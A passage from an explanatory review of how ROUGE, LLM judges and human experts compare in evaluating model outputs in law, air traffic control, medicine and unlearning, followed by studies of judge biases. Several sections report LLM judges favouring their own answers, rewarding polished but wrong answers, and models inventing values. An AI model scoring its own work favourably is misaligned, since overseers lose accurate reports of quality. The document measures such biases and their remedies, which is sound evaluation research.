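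*Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025) uses the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris." to illustrate the problem. The first column of scores comes from the paper, whose software apparently treats "The" and "the" as different words. The other two columns therefore show the formulas' results when capital letters and punctuation are ignored.

| Answer | ROUGE-L recall, as reported | ROUGE-L recall, adjusted | ROUGE-1 recall, adjusted |
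|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

ROUGE-L gives its highest score to the answer that names the wrong city. Better handling of capital letters and punctuation narrows the gap but doesn't close it. ROUGE-1 ranks the three answers correctly, but the Marseille answer would still pass most cut-offs.

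Singh and colleagues asked six people to check an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 360 answers from models that had undergone unlearning. The judge's verdicts closely matched the human verdicts, while ROUGE-L scores separated correct from incorrect answers poorly. All six people gave the same verdict on 96.7% of the answers. They saw the judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have raised the agreement, although the answers were short and factual, which limited how much the judge's verdict could sway them.

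The choice of test also changed which unlearning method did better. On questions about famous people, GradDiff had a ROUGE score of 1.6 out of 100, slightly better than the 1.8 of JensUn, the method that Singh and colleagues propose. In their own test, which replaced ROUGE with an LLM judge, the GradDiff model retained 22.1% of the facts and the JensUn model 6.1%. Their test also asked each question in several ways and counted a fact as remembered if any answer was correct, so some of the reversal may come from the extra questions.

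ROUGE can also make unlearning look less successful than it was. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) describes two such errors on TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. A model that had forgotten a fact sometimes gave a wrong answer phrased like the reference and got a high ROUGE-L score, as if it still remembered. Correct answers about facts it was supposed to keep could score low because they were worded differently from the reference, as if unlearning had damaged that knowledge.

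The two kinds of score can also agree on this task. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.924 between ROUGE-L and an LLM judge over 1,280 answers to prompts designed to extract the removed facts. This may be because most answers either stated the fact in the expected words or didn't mention it, and both methods can score such answers easily. Even with a correlation this high, there can be individual errors like the one about Marseille, and a single remaining fact can matter if the purpose is to delete someone's private data.

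## Comparisons in law, air traffic control and medicine

Some professional texts follow a fixed form. German law students analyse a case in a set order, and air traffic controllers use standard phrases so that pilots don't misunderstand them. Two 2026 studies had such texts scored by ROUGE, an LLM judge and human experts. ROUGE did much better than it had on news summaries. It did less well on answers to patients' questions, where the wording is freer. None of the LLM judges used G-Eval's probability weighting.

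### German law exams

Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026), in *BenGER*, had 12 LLMs answer legal questions from three collections:

- 581 exam cases from a journal for law students, each with a published model solution
- 15 new exam cases, for which law students, graduates and a few laypeople also wrote 220 solutions, 155 of them with help from an LLM
- 531 short questions that need a yes or no and a brief justification

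For each legal issue in an exam solution, the writer must state the rule, define its terms, apply them to the facts and draw a conclusion, in that order. In a case about a stolen bicycle, for example, a good writer defines "taking" before asking whether the suspect took the bicycle. Two good solutions will therefore share many definitions, citations and stock phrases.

The judge, GPT-5.4 mini, read the case, the model solution and the candidate solution, and awarded up to 100 points over ten criteria. Correct results were worth 20 points, applying the law to the facts 15, and language and formalities together only 5. The rubric called for comparable credit for defensible solutions that differed from the model solution.

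To compare the scores with human grades, Nagl and colleagues selected 45 solutions to the new cases. Each case had one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using an LLM and one by an LLM alone. Three reviewers graded each solution on the same rubric without knowing its origin. The table shows Pearson correlations with their average grade. METEOR is another word-overlap metric. Nagl and colleagues don't say which variant of ROUGE they used.

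| Method | 30 solutions by people | 15 solutions by LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| METEOR | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| LLM judge | 0.76 | 0.64 |

ROUGE correlated at 0.68 with the human grades over all 45 solutions, and at 0.69 with the judge's scores for the 180 LLM solutions to these cases. The paper's headline figure, the judge's correlation of 0.76 with the human grades, covers only the solutions by people. On the 15 LLM solutions with human grades, the judge's correlation was 0.64, slightly lower than ROUGE's, but 15 texts are far too few to say which is better. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's correlation on these texts runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

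The reviewers often disagreed. On a typical solution, their highest and lowest grades were 24 points apart. Averaging three grades removes much of this noise. The average had a reliability of 0.84, which by Cumlin's formula allows a correlation of up to 0.92, so both ROUGE and the judge had room to improve.

### Why overlap tracked the grades

The fixed style only partly explains the correlation, because ROUGE, the judge and the reviewers also all used the same model solution. If a candidate leaves out a legal issue that the model solution discusses, a reviewer takes off points and the ROUGE score falls because the matching words are missing. Some correlation is therefore built into the design, as Nagl and colleagues acknowledge. A harder test would use many solutions that reach a defensible result through different reasoning, since these could deserve a high grade despite sharing few words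 with the model solution.

Length also matters, because a short solution leaves many of the reference's words unmatched and is likely to skip legal issues. On the new cases, the three LLMs with the lowest judge scores averaged 690 to 825 words per solution, while the top three averaged 1,350 to 2,190. When Nagl and colleagues controlled for length statistically, the link between word overlap and human grades weakened but did not disappear. This control may remove some real differences in quality, because leaving out an issue makes a solution both shorter and worse.

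Nagl and colleagues also tested whether the judge favored text that resembled the model solution. They subtracted the human grade from the judge's score and correlated the difference with ROUGE. The correlation was −0.44, so the judge rewarded overlap less than the reviewers did.

This is reassuring, but the judge's narrower range of scores could explain it. Its averages for the LLMs ran from 38 to 69, while the human averages, based on only one or two solutions per LLM, ran from 20 to 78. A judge that rarely gives extreme grades will score weak solutions too high and strong ones too low. Since strong solutions also have more overlap, the correlation would be negative even if wording had no effect on the judge's scores. The narrower range could also hide a mild preference for overlap.

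### Air traffic control

Controllers' messages are far shorter than law exams, and a single wrong instruction can be dangerous. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) transcribed the radio traffic of a small plane touring the San Francisco Bay. Nine LLMs then played the controller, replying to the pilot's 36 messages in order. Different prompts and repeated runs brought the total to 19,440 replies.

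The judge, GPT-5.5, rated replies from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, including correctness, safety and overall quality. It received the real controller's reply as one example of a good answer. An expert then rated 180 of the same replies.

Near the end of the flight, the pilot told the tower at Palo Alto that he wanted to land and stop. The real controller told him where the plane ahead was. The table shows three of the LLMs' replies to the same call. The ROUGE-L scores for the two bad replies come from the paper, and the score for the good one is calculated with the same formula.

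| Reply | ROUGE-L | Judge | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cessna 715 Mike Tango runway 31 cleared to land. | 0.34 | 5 | 5 |
| Cessna 715 Mike Tango, taxi to the run-up via zulu. | 0.39 | 1 | 2 |
| An instruction to contact ground control about taxiing and parking | 0.33 | 1 | 2 |

The second reply tells a plane in the air to drive to the area where pilots test their engines before take-off. It still gets the highest ROUGE-L score because it shares six words with the real reply in the same order. Four are the plane's call sign, and the other two are "to" and "the".

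Averaging many replies partly cancels out such errors. The next table gives Spearman correlations for single replies and for the nine models' averages. Embedding similarity converts each text into a list of numbers meant to represent its meaning and measures how close the two lists are.

| Comparison | Single replies | Model averages |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L and judge | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| ROUGE-L and expert | 0.34 | 0.81 |
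| Judge and expert | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Embedding similarity and judge | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Embedding similarity and expert | 0.09 | 0.28 |

ROUGE-L ranked the models almost exactly as the judge did, but it was only moderately useful for single replies, and embedding similarity was nearly useless for them. Ghazanfari and colleagues suggest that this is because all air traffic messages have similar meanings when measured by embeddings. A right and a wrong instruction may differ by one runway number, which ROUGE-L at least counts as a missing word.

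All these figures are less certain because of how Ghazanfari and colleagues chose the replies. For each combination of model, prompt and condition, the judge rated only the 25 replies most similar to the real controller's, out of at most 108. This would often have left out correct replies in different words, which ROUGE-L is most likely to underrate, so the figures may make ROUGE-L look better than it is. But leaving out the least similar replies also narrows the range of scores, which usually lowers a correlation.

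The expert's ratings also have problems, which make the correlations of 0.81 and 0.86 weaker evidence than they appear. The rating form displayed the judge's scores, which probably pulled the expert's ratings towards them. The expert also rated 20 replies per model, always ten that the judge had scored high, five medium and five low. That is a sensible way to check the judge, but it means that the expert's average for a model doesn't reflect how often the model made mistakes.

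Even after seeing the judge's scores, the expert rated the replies 0.79 points higher on average, and 1.44 points higher when the judge had given a 1 or 2. Anyone using the judge's scores to pass or fail replies would first need to calibrate them.

### When the style improves and the content does not

The air traffic study also shows how changing the prompt can raise ROUGE-L without making the replies more correct. Ghazanfari and colleagues gave the models a full transcript of a different flight as a worked example. ROUGE-L rose for eight of the nine models, by an average of 0.016, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.008). The judge's overall rating rose for only five models, by an average of 0.036 points on the five-point scale, which could easily be chance (p = 0.55).

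This is probably because a transcript of another flight shows how controllers talk, but not which instruction this pilot needs now. The judge's ratings fit this explanation. Across all conditions, the models averaged about 4.1 for using call signs and for being brief, but only 2.1 for correctness. The expert gave higher marks but also rated correctness lowest.

Another change increased the replies' overlap with the real ones but led the models to invent more information. Normally, each model saw its own earlier replies in the conversation. When Ghazanfari and colleagues replaced these with the real controller's replies, BLEU-1, which counts shared single words, rose for all nine models. But the judge's rating for not inventing information fell from 2.9 to 2.4. The real controllers had mentioned things like wind and air pressure, and the models began to mention them too, with made-up values.

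ROUGE-L did detect a more obvious failure. With the longest and strictest prompt, models often answered just "Roger" when the pilot needed an instruction, and kept doing so as their short replies accumulated in the conversation. ROUGE-L fell from 0.244 with the simplest prompt to 0.159 with this one.

### Answers to patients

Medical language has many fixed terms, but a doctor can explain a disease to a patient in many ways. In *Automating evaluation of LLM-generated responses to patient questions about rare diseases*, Zhao, Oh and colleagues (2026) collected answers from seven LLMs to 25 questions about a group of rare lymphatic diseases. Three specialist physicians rated the accuracy of each answer from 1 to 5 without knowing which model wrote it.

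The physicians rated GPT-4's answers highest, at 4.77 on average, so Zhao and colleagues used them as the references and tested the scoring methods on the other 150 answers. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each method's scores and the physicians' average ratings.

| Method | With reference | Without reference |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.33 | – |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | – |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.76 | 0.69 |
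| Qwen3 32B as judge | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B as judge | 0.51 | 0.18 |

This comparison is fairer to ROUGE than the one on SummEval, where G-Eval read the article and ROUGE didn't. Here ROUGE-L and the judges in the first column all had the same reference, and every judge still did better. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it had written the references, but it also did well without them. (The paper's text gives 0.66 for that result instead of the 0.69 in its table.)

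DeepSeek-R1 14B depended much more on the reference. Without one, its scores tracked the physicians' judgments less closely than ROUGE-L scores did. Even a simple comparison with a good answer can therefore be more useful than a score from a small model that may lack knowledge of the disease.

GPT-4 also made serious mistakes. It gave high scores to some well-organised answers that were wrong about how a disease works or whether it is inherited, and it sometimes marked down cautious wording that the physicians accepted.

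ROUGE-L ranked the six remaining models better than its item-level correlation might suggest. The averages published by Zhao and colleagues imply a Kendall's tau with the physicians' ranking of about 0.55 for ROUGE-L and 0.87 for GPT-4 using the reference, though they stress that the word-overlap rankings differed from the physicians'. Like the physicians, ROUGE-L ranked Phi-4 first. Its main error was ranking Gemma 2 last, while the physicians ranked it fourth. With six models, one such error has a large effect on the correlation.

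### Summaries of patient records

Summaries of patient records often have no reference to compare with. In *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries*, Borisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026) had six LLMs summarise the Russian-language records of 30 patients for radiologists about to interpret an abdominal scan. Eighteen radiologists, in groups of three, rated the summaries, with each group agreeing on a score.

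Since nobody had written ideal summaries, Borisov and colleagues calculated ROUGE-1 against the full record, which was 2,000 to 4,600 words long. The table gives each model's averages, with the radiologists' relevance ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Model | Relevance | ROUGE-1 | Summaries with unsupported information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.83 | 0.38 | 90% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3.80 | 0.35 | 70% |
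| Gemma 2 27B | 3.57 | 0.37 | 73% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.27 | 0.34 | 67% |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.60 | 0.32 | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.36 | 0.29 | 60% |

Borisov and colleagues conclude that ROUGE and similar metrics are poorly suited to this task, partly because any summary shares few words with a much longer record. This lowers the scores, but ROUGE-1 still ranked the six models in nearly the same order as the radiologists' relevance ratings did, with a Spearman correlation of 0.94. This may be because fuller summaries repeat more of the record's words and also contain more of what a radiologist needs.

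The last column gives a reason not to rely on that ranking, because the model with the highest ROUGE-1 score also wrote the summaries that most often contained information missing from the record. Oddly, radiologists rated the same model's summaries as the most relevant, so the paper may have reversed the scale for this criterion. ROUGE-1 scores can't resolve the question, because the metric treats a harmless rewording and an invented diagnosis alike.

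The LLM judges agreed with the radiologists only moderately. For relevance, Mistral Small 3.1 did best, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.76. With two sets of scores, here apparently the judge's and the radiologists', a coefficient of 0.5 means no correlation, and 0.76 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.52. The same judge's 0.63 for coherence corresponds to 0.26. These figures are for individual summaries, so they can't be compared directly with ROUGE-1's 0.94, which is for whole models.

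Other medical studies report modest to excellent agreement between LLM judges and clinicians. A review, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), found correlations between 0.40 and 0.94 in 13 studies, with a median of 0.69. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that OpenAI's o3-mini and clinicians had an agreement of 0.818, where 1 is perfect, on summaries of patient records. The model took an average of 22 seconds per summary, and the clinicians took ten minutes. The benchmark *MedHELM* (2025) relies mainly on a panel of LLM judges and uses ROUGE only as a secondary measure because ROUGE has limited agreement with clinical judgement.

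An average can hide clinically important failures. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open models as judges of documents from a German hospital. For summaries of clinical reports, most judges rated thoroughness about as well as the experts did, but every judge's ratings of succinctness were off by more than a point on average. In letters to cancer patients, judges detected between 13% and 90% of clinical errors, depending on the model and prompt. A hospital therefore can't assume that a good result with one judge or on one criterion will carry over to another.

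### When word overlap is informative

Fixed wording helps ROUGE, but it isn't enough. In the three collections of German law questions, ROUGE agreed with the judge much better on long answers than on short ones. All three used the same judge model and the same 12 LLMs, except that the smaller Google model was a different one for the new exam cases. The table compares ROUGE with the judge, using Pearson correlations for single answers and Spearman correlations for the LLMs' averages. The last two figures in the right-hand column were calculated from Nagl and colleagues' published averages.

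| Collection | Average answer length, by LLM | Single answers | LLM averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| New exam cases | 691–2,355 words | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Published exam cases | 699–2,796 words | 0.52 | 0.91 |
| Short questions | 49–167 words | 0.25 | −0.09 |

A long model solution contains many definitions, citations and conclusions, and a weak candidate will miss many of them. No single word has much effect on the grade or the ROUGE score. On the short questions, the yes-or-no decision alone was worth 40 of the 100 points. Two answers can cite the same law and share most of their words but reach opposite conclusions, like the answers that named Paris and Marseille.

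Averaging did not help on the short questions, even with more than 6,000 answers. Llama 4 had the highest average ROUGE score but ranked ninth on the judge's scores, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ROUGE score and ranked third with the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote by far the longest answers, which may have lowered its ROUGE score on question after question, and averaging doesn't remove a consistent penalty.

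For ROUGE to rank systems well, their quality also has to differ enough. In the air traffic study, the judge's average ratings ranged from 1.45 for Mixtral to 3.13 for GPT-5.4, and ROUGE-L easily separated the strongest models from the weakest but was less helpful for choosing among the best. Averaged over all prompts and conditions, ROUGE-L ranked Claude Sonnet 4.6 first and GPT-5.4 third, whereas the judge ranked GPT-5.4 first and Claude second. The judge was itself an OpenAI model, so its higher rating for GPT-5.4 doesn't prove ROUGE-L wrong. A team choosing between those two models would need experts to compare their replies without seeing either score.

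## Experiments on the biases of LLM judges

An LLM judge is biased if its score depends on something other than quality, such as who wrote the text, how long it is or where a score appears in the rubric. To test for a bias, researchers vary one of these features and try to hold quality constant, which is usually the harder part.

### G-Eval's scores for human and GPT-3.5 summaries

Liu and colleagues ran an early test on G-Eval, using the dataset in which annotators had compared freelance writers' news summaries with GPT-3.5's. They grouped the pairs by whether annotators had preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's, or called a tie. They then scored every summary using G-Eval with GPT-4 as the judge.

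The human summaries scored higher in the group where annotators preferred them than in the group where annotators preferred GPT-3.5's, so the scores partly followed human preferences. But GPT-3.5's summaries scored higher on average than the human ones in all three groups.

Liu and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that good summaries are hard to tell apart. The annotators agreed little more than they would have by chance (alpha of 0.07), so a preference for the human summary is weak evidence that it was better. The second is that GPT-4 may judge summaries by the same criteria that GPT-3.5 uses to write them.

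The experiment can't show which explanation is right. If GPT-3.5's summaries were slightly better and the groups were close to random, an unbiased judge would also have given them the higher average in every group.

### When favouring your own answer is not a bias

Self-preference counts as a bias only if the quality of the answers doesn't explain it. A model that solves 80 of 100 maths problems should often prefer its own answers to those of a model that solves 50.

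*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with answers that a program can check. It found that stronger models favoured their own outputs more, but that much of this preference was correct. The harmful cases, in which a judge chose its own wrong answer over a right one, persisted mainly on questions where the judge had done badly itself.

Even that may not be self-preference, because a model that can't solve a problem may also fail to tell a correct solution from an incorrect one, regardless of who wrote the incorrect one. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*. They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two, replaced it with another model's equally unsuccessful answer, and asked the judge again. They counted only the difference between the two results as self-preference.

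A test on CNN and Daily Mail articles found no sign that GPT-4 favoured its own summaries over those of other models. GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries an average vote of 49%, but it gave other models' worse summaries about 67%. Without the second figure as a control, the first would look like a serious bias. The test used only 59 cases, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were worse. It didn't test whether GPT-4 favours model-written summaries over human ones.

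Across 37,448 comparisons, the control removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That average includes judges whose remaining preference was below zero, which offset large biases in some others. Qwen2.5 72B gave its own wrong maths answers an average vote of 54%, and 20 percentage points of this remained after the control. Most of the judges were older models, and all the tests were pairwise.

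### Self-preference on medical answers

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 620 clinical questions from practising US physicians. Eight models answered every question. Without seeing the models' names, each model then scored all eight answers from 0 to 5 on five criteria and ranked them.

To control for quality, Ansari and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same answer. An excellent answer should do well with every judge, so what matters is whether its own model ranks it higher than the other seven do. All eight models did:

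| Judge | Places higher in the ranking | Difference in score (0–5 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 |

The average was 1.22 places. This slightly overstates the effect, because the other judges also move their own answers up. When a judge moves its own answer up one place, the other seven answers fall by an average of a seventh of a place. Correcting for this reduces the average to about 1.07.

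The scores are harder to interpret because they reflect both self-preference and leniency. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. It was probably strict with all answers. G-Eval produces only scores, so any test of it for self-preference has to account for the judge's overall strictness.

The judges also read all eight answers in one prompt, which makes comparison easier than in G-Eval. The ranking bias may therefore differ in size when a judge scores one output at a time.

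Removing the five criteria hardly changed the bias, which averaged 1.26 places on a sample of 100 questions. In simulated consultations with patients, the bias was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. However, Ansari and colleagues had not finished their physician review, so the results show that the judges disagreed about their own answers, but not which judge was right.

### Yes-or-no criteria

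A precise rubric might leave less room for self-preference. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using criteria that a program can verify, such as "no commas" or whether computer code passes a test. They measured how often a judge marked a criterion as met when the output had actually failed it. They then divided the rate for the judge's own outputs by the rate for unrelated models' outputs, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

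On instructions like "no commas", 11 of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but only two of those ratios were statistically significant. On code, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own faulty programs as those of unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 made few mistakes as a judge (97% of its verdicts were correct). Its own bugs may also have been harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only programs of similar difficulty, the ratio fell to between 7 and 15.

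The result most relevant to G-Eval comes from a comparison of judging methods on the instruction task. Self-preference was clearly stronger in pairwise comparison than in single-output scoring, and about the same in single-output scoring as with yes-or-no criteria. A judge may favour its own answer more readily when a competing answer appears beside it. The comparison excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models because of cost.

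Pombal and colleagues also used HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by people. No program can check these criteria, so the reference was a majority vote of five judges. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, GPT-5 overrated its own responses by 4.6 points out of 100 and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no bias towards its own.

The same data shows that an unrelated judge can be less accurate than a model judging itself. Gemma 3 4B underrated GPT-5 by 12.5 points, nearly three times the amount by which GPT-5 overrated itself. A team that switches to a small model to avoid self-preference could therefore end up with less accurate scores.

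### Some judges mark themselves down

In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 LLMs judge its own answers against others of roughly equal quality. Two other LLMs first scored the 20 models' answers to 100 prompts. Answers to the same prompt counted as equal if their scores differed by at most 0.25 on a ten-point scale. Each judge saw every pair in both orders.

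LongCat-Flash-Chat had the highest self-preference, 0.31. It chose its own answer in both orders for 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43% for pairs of other models' answers, and self-preference is the difference between the two rates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, −0.23, with a rate of 19% and a baseline of 42%. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers and nine significantly disfavoured them.

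The method has two weaknesses. The scoring LLMs differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, twice the gap allowed within an "equal" pair. Many of these pairs were therefore probably unequal. The baseline also includes each pair in both directions, so a judge's preference for one style cancels out. As a result, if a judge favors long answers and also writes them, the method counts this as self-preference.

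Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, used a method closer to G-Eval. Twelve models wrote captions for 4,500 images and scored all the captions one at a time, with a prompt from a captioning metric that, like G-Eval, uses token probabilities. After adjusting for caption quality and each judge's strictness, every model rated its own captions higher than the average judge did, even when the prompt included human-written reference captions. The adjusted scores measure how much a judge differs from the others, so they don't show how many points it adds to its own captions.

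### Telling the judge who wrote the text

Writing style may reveal the author, so in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models choose story elements instead of writing them. Each model chose sets of 20 from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same ten models then judged the sets one at a time, scoring them from 1 to 7 on four criteria, including originality and coherence.

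When the sets were unlabeled, Kimi K2.6 gave its own sets an average of 4.88 and other models' sets 3.79. But most of the other judges also rated Kimi's sets highly. Excluding two judges that hardly distinguished between sets, average self-preference was 0.003 points, practically zero, once Chae and colleagues accounted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges.

The result doesn't rule out self-preference when LLMs judge ordinary text. Judges might favour their own outputs because the phrasing is familiar, and an experiment that removes that phrasing can't detect this.

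Chae and colleagues then told the judges that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The "your own selection" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the other label, but who had actually chosen the set made no significant difference.

Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's. Neither judge did both. On research proposals, the label "your own" raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered feasibility scores.

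### Remedies for self-preference

Leaving out a label such as "your own draft" has no drawback and avoids the effect that Chae and colleagues measured. Hiding model names seems to help less. When Ansari and colleagues showed the judges the names, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges apparently favoured their own answers even without names, and seeing the names may have led some of them to rank more cautiously.

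*Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025) went further by disguising the style of each answer, replacing just two words with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and chose their own wrong answers less often. However, the judge no longer scores the original text, and in a medical or legal answer, even a close synonym can change the meaning.

Evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning reduces self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reports that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning increased self-preference in some Qwen models. Pombal and colleagues found no reduction when they raised the reasoning effort of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, although accuracy improved slightly. Longer reasoning also makes each verdict more expensive, so it is hard to justify solely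 as a way to reduce self-preference.

Yang and colleagues had LLM judges compare two texts separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the text that won on most of these criteria won overall. This reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5%. The method requires judging each pair of texts in both orders, so it can't be applied directly to G-Eval, which scores one text at a time. Another option is to use a judge from a different model family or a panel of several judges.

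### Length and polished wording

A longer answer may contain more useful information or only more words. Researchers can separate the effect of length from that of information by adding filler to an answer without changing its content. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), which studies single-output scoring, uses an LLM to add a few explanatory or transitional phrases. An unbiased judge should give both versions the same score.

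In pairwise comparisons, the effect of length depends on the judge. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that three judges favoured answers expanded with filler, with bias scores between 0.24 and 0.44. Claude favoured the shorter version (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). In a control test that compared complete answers with truncated ones, all five judges preferred the complete version in at least 88% of cases, so even the judges that penalised filler rewarded useful content.

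*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found much less length bias. All 21 of its judges had a bias below 0.011 on a set of chatbot answers. The paper suggests that the problem has shrunk over the past two generations of models. The study used a different measure, one rubric and one way of varying length, and warns against applying the result to other settings.

Ansari and colleagues found a strong link between length and scores in recent models. Among answers to the same medical question, those twice as long scored on average 0.59 points higher on the 0–5 scale and ranked 1.31 places higher, after accounting for which model wrote the answer. They didn't lengthen the answers with filler, though, so some of the longer answers may have scored higher because they were more complete.

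This affects how to adjust for length. Suppose a 200-word answer scores 3.6 and a 400-word answer scores 4.1. Subtracting 0.59 for the doubling lowers the longer answer's score to 3.51, which reverses the ranking. The correction is right if the extra 200 words were filler, but it penalises the better answer if they contained a necessary warning about side effects. Deciding how much to subtract requires human ratings or pairs of texts with the same content.

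The effect of polished wording is harder to isolate because good organisation is often part of quality. GPT-4 gave high scores to some well-organised but wrong answers about rare diseases, which suggests that a judge can reward polish despite errors. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long answers still received high scores when paired with unrelated questions. A confident tone could similarly raise scores, but showing that would require comparing two versions of an answer that state the same facts with different degrees of certainty.

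### Order in pairs and in rubrics

Judging each pair in both orders shows whether a judge favors the first or second text, but it takes twice as many judgments. The baseline rates from Yang and colleagues imply that, for pairs of other models' answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same text in both orders about 84% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 16%. The answers in these pairs were close in quality, so the judges would probably be more consistent on pairs with a clearer difference.

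Even when an LLM judge scores a single text, the order in which the rubric lists the scores and their descriptions can affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models on SummEval and three other datasets. They rotated the list so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge without position bias should therefore choose each of the five positions 20% of the time.

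| Judge on SummEval | Chose first position | Chose last position | Gain in correlation from ten different orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 |

Gemma 3 27B had the strongest bias, choosing the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. Each gain in the table is the improvement from averaging over ten different orders, relative to ten runs of the usual order. The gain for Qwen3.5 27B was not statistically significant.

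Some of the gain probably comes from averaging rather than from removing the bias. Xu and colleagues normally ran the judges at a temperature of 0, which makes repeated answers nearly identical, so running the same prompt ten times adds little information. Ten different prompts can produce fractional averages that separate tied texts. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, which fits this explanation.

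For the judges that benefited, three orders gave about two-thirds of the improvement and five gave about 85%, so a team can use three to five runs per score instead of all ten. The remedy can matter even when the overall correlation hardly changes, because the order of the rubric changed which candidate came first on 15% to 41% of prompts.

The original G-Eval prompt for coherence doesn't describe each score on its 1-to-5 scale, so this bias applies mainly to versions with more detailed rubrics. Xu and colleagues also found that when one prompt covered several criteria, their order affected the scores. G-Eval avoids this by using a separate prompt for each criterion, which requires more requests.

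### Changing the labels or adding a reference

*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Dou and colleagues, 2025) measured how often changes to a rubric altered the score of an unchanged text. The table gives the results for 2,780 responses. The standard prompt listed the scores from 1 to 5 and had no reference answer.

| Change to the prompt | Scores changed, GPT-4o | Scores changed, Qwen3 8B |
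|---|---|---|
| List the scores from 5 to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| Use the letters E to A | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Add a reference answer with a score of 5 | 45.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-4o's score changed, it moved by about 1.2 points on average. Reversing the list or changing the labels gives the judge no new information about the text, so those changes are a sign of instability. (A judge's preference for particular numbers may contribute.)

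A reference, by contrast, gives the judge information that can reveal an error or a missing fact, so a changed score may be better. In the rare-disease test, adding a reference improved GPT-4's agreement with the physicians slightly and DeepSeek-R1 14B's much more.

The main drawback of references is the work of writing good ones. They can also make the judge penalise valid answers that take another approach, which is a familiar problem with ROUGE. The captioning experiment showed that they don't eliminate self-preference. A reference also changes so many scores that results from prompts with and without one aren't comparable.

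### Lenient and strict judges

Some LLM judges are more lenient than others, which is easy to see when several score the same texts. In the story experiment, the average score a judge gave to other models' sets ranged from 3.50 (Claude Opus 4.7) to 6.02 (Mistral Large 3) on the seven-point scale. Scores from different judges therefore aren't directly comparable.

Calibration can correct a judge's constant error, but it can't fix a judge that gives nearly everything the same score. On every criterion, Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick each put at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Subtracting two points from every rating would lower the scores without better separating good sets from bad ones.

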